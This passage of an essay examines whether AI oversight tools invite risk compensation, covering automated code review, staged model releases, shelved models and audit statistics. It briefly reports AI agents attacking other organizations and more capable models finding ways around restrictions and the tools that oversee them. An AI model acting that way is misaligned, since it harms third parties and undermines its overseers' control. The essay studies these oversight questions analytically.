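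Reverts are also an incomplete measure of faults, because developers often repair a fault instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, though some of these may have repaired old faults, which would be an improvement. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But neither measure would count faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people were now looking less closely.

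The table applies the study's review rates to every 100 changes the company made in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing in total, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold because the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The company used automated review instead, and the share of changes reviewed this way rose from 19 to 84 percent.

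Whether this was risk compensation depends on what the company would have done without automated reviewers. Output grew because of AI tools and perhaps the chief technology officer's target, not because of better oversight. Similarly, steam engines and ironworks would have increased coal mining even without the Davy lamp. But without automated reviewers, managers might not have let so much code through unread. He et al. can't test this, because everyone got the automated reviewers at about the same time.

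Overreliance may also lead people to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) derives this from a model of a reviewer who decides how much of a draft to check. A reviewer who overrates the drafter checks less, finishes sooner and misses more errors. In a small experiment, the reviewer did check less and was no more lenient about what it checked. But this reviewer was an AI model whose instructions spelled out the downside of checking, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how people behave.

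### Wider release behind safeguards

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The arrangement began in June, after Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April because of the damage it might do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the first Fable passed high-risk requests, such as certain questions about cyberattacks or biology, to a less capable model that couldn't fulfil them. Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model "that we've made safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)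 reports that the company repeated the split in September.

By Anthropic's own account, safeguards allowed the wider release of Fable, much as the Davy lamp allowed Walker Colliery to reopen. This doesn't mean the release did more harm than good. One can't calculate an offset share, because the public had no access to such a model before, so there was no earlier level of harm to reduce. The release gave people a more useful model and exposed them to a new risk, whose size depends on how well the safeguards work. Rerouting is aimed at customers who ask for something dangerous. It does much less about the model's mistakes in ordinary work, which increase as more people use it.

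Anthropic has made a similar exchange within the company. In May 2026 it wrote that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do kept growing. If failures became one-fifth as common but each did five times as much damage, the expected harm would be unchanged. Anthropic doesn't say how large either change was.

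### Companies that hold back

In the previous section's models, a safety gain can lead to more risk only if fear of an accident was holding someone back. Philip Trammell thought in 2024 that such fear was hardly holding AI companies back. By late 2026 there was much more evidence of restraint, especially at OpenAI.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development to improve its safeguards (NPR, 2026). According to TechSpot, OpenAI did so because its agents had attacked other organizations and because it had delayed its new Astra model over "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal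 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

A company that shelves a model still has a finished or nearly finished product it would like to sell. If it later gets a better monitor or training method, it can release that model or a stronger one. Shelving a model therefore lowers the risk now but can lead to risk compensation later.

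OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra. If the new model met the standards that the old one had failed, the restraint worked as intended. But a fixed standard can act like Wilde's target level of risk. Each time safety methods improve, a more capable model can pass, and the risk from each release stays near the limit. Having no standard would still be worse, since OpenAI might then have released GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

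A company can also lower its standard. In 2025 OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Critics objected to this clause, understandably, because it makes OpenAI's safety requirements depend on its least careful competitor.

### How far the analogy holds

Several conditions that seemed to encourage risk compensation in mines and cars also exist with AI. The safeguards are easy to notice, since users know when Claude stops asking for permission and companies advertise a model's protections when they release it. Developers compete for customers, as racing drivers compete for places. The harm can also fall on third parties, such as the organizations OpenAI's agents attacked, which had no say in how much autonomy the agents had.

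Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that older lessons about safety apply to AI, and that people are wrong to treat it as too new for them. They point out that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because safety also depends on deadlines, incentives and who listens to warnings. A classifier's test score therefore doesn't show how safe a company will be when it uses the classifier to run ten times as many agents.

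But an offset is harder to measure for AI, because an AI system may respond to the tool that oversees it, whereas firedamp did not respond to the Davy lamp. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. An oversight tool could therefore become less effective after a new model arrives, even if users and developers are as careful as before. Anyone who calculated the offset share from the resulting accidents would wrongly attribute them to less careful people instead of the new model. The nearest parallel is two ships with radar, each altering course in response to the other, but both ships' officers were trying to avoid a collision, and an AI system may not share its overseer's aim.

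A driver who follows too closely because of better brakes might cause a crash involving a few cars, while a fault in an AI model or its safeguards can affect everyone who uses the model, which may be millions of people. When one AI model checks another's work, both may miss the same errors. An oversight tool could prevent thousands of small accidents and still do harm overall if it led a company to allow a very large one.

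Finally, nobody keeps accident records for AI agents comparable to the counts of road deaths that police have kept for a century. The worst accidents people worry about have never happened, and good behavior in the past doesn't rule them out. *Counting the Bandages* notes that if a system makes an error in a fraction *q* of its tasks, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent audits is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* is 3/*q*. It therefore takes about 150 clean audits to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. By then the model would probably have changed. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026.

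### Oversight that reveals danger

Oversight tools can also make people more cautious, because many of them exist to find problems. The Davy lamp's flame, for example, grew taller when gas was building up. The best example from AI is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it and disliking the results. Without the tests, the company might have released the model on schedule. The August slowdown is weaker evidence, because the company was reacting partly to attacks that had already happened.

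*Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers could justify the safety of their systems, predicts a similar response to near misses. If developers caught an AI system making a competent attempt at something catastrophic, they would probably watch all similar systems more closely and might withdraw them. A risk estimate that assumes developers will carry on as before would then be too high.

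The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people might adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, and become more cautious as the stakes rise. As an example of how expensive failures can be for a developer, he cites Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But Kroll and colleagues cite the same aircraft as a case where business pressure led a company to suppress safety work, so the prospect of such losses evidently didn't make Boeing careful enough.

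The same monitor can make people more cautious when it detects something alarming and less cautious when it detects nothing for months. In the second case, they can't easily tell whether the system is behaving well or the monitor is missing problems. Both effects can also occur in sequence, as when a company shelves a model after a test reveals a danger, then releases a more powerful one because it has a new safeguard. The opposing view is therefore probably right about tools that have just found a problem, but less convincing about tools that have found nothing for a long time.

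### Limits, audits and exposure figures

One remedy is to set a fixed limit on an agent's autonomy, so that a better monitor can't become a reason to allow more. Mitchell and colleagues go furthest in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risk to safety rises as people hand over control. Less drastic limits include denying an agent access to passwords, or letting it read but not alter a company's database. Auto mode also has some built-in limits. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, and after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. But customers can choose a different mode, so these limits are weaker than the roof control plans that American coal mines have to follow.

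Anthropic opposes any rule that a human must approve every action, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in this position, but its test of 1,053 people supports it. A limit on what an agent can reach, unlike an approval rule, doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But it also rules out useful work, so customers will press for exceptions.

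Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* suggests policies that cap AI capability, and evaluations that show developers when they are underestimating the risk. A shared cap would also protect a careful company from less careful rivals. Until governments agree on a rule, each company decides for itself whether to limit capability. OpenAI has said it supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and a California bill on independent safety assessments.

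Companies that use AI could also set a minimum for human review. He and colleagues recommend targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also recommend that companies decide in advance which changes need no human reviewer and track the code that people no longer read. *Counting the Bandages* proposes letting a company drop review for a type of task only after enough clean audits of that type. Under both proposals, a company would decide how much checking it wants in advance, so that work pressure doesn't determine the amount.

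Finally, developers could publish measures of exposure along with incident rates: how many people use an agent, how many actions it takes, how much access it has and how often a person is watching. Otherwise, a falling rate of incidents per session could hide a rising total. Anthropic already publishes some of this. It reports that the share of GitHub software projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If each person used it as much as before, the rate of incidents would have had to halve in about six weeks to keep the total the same.
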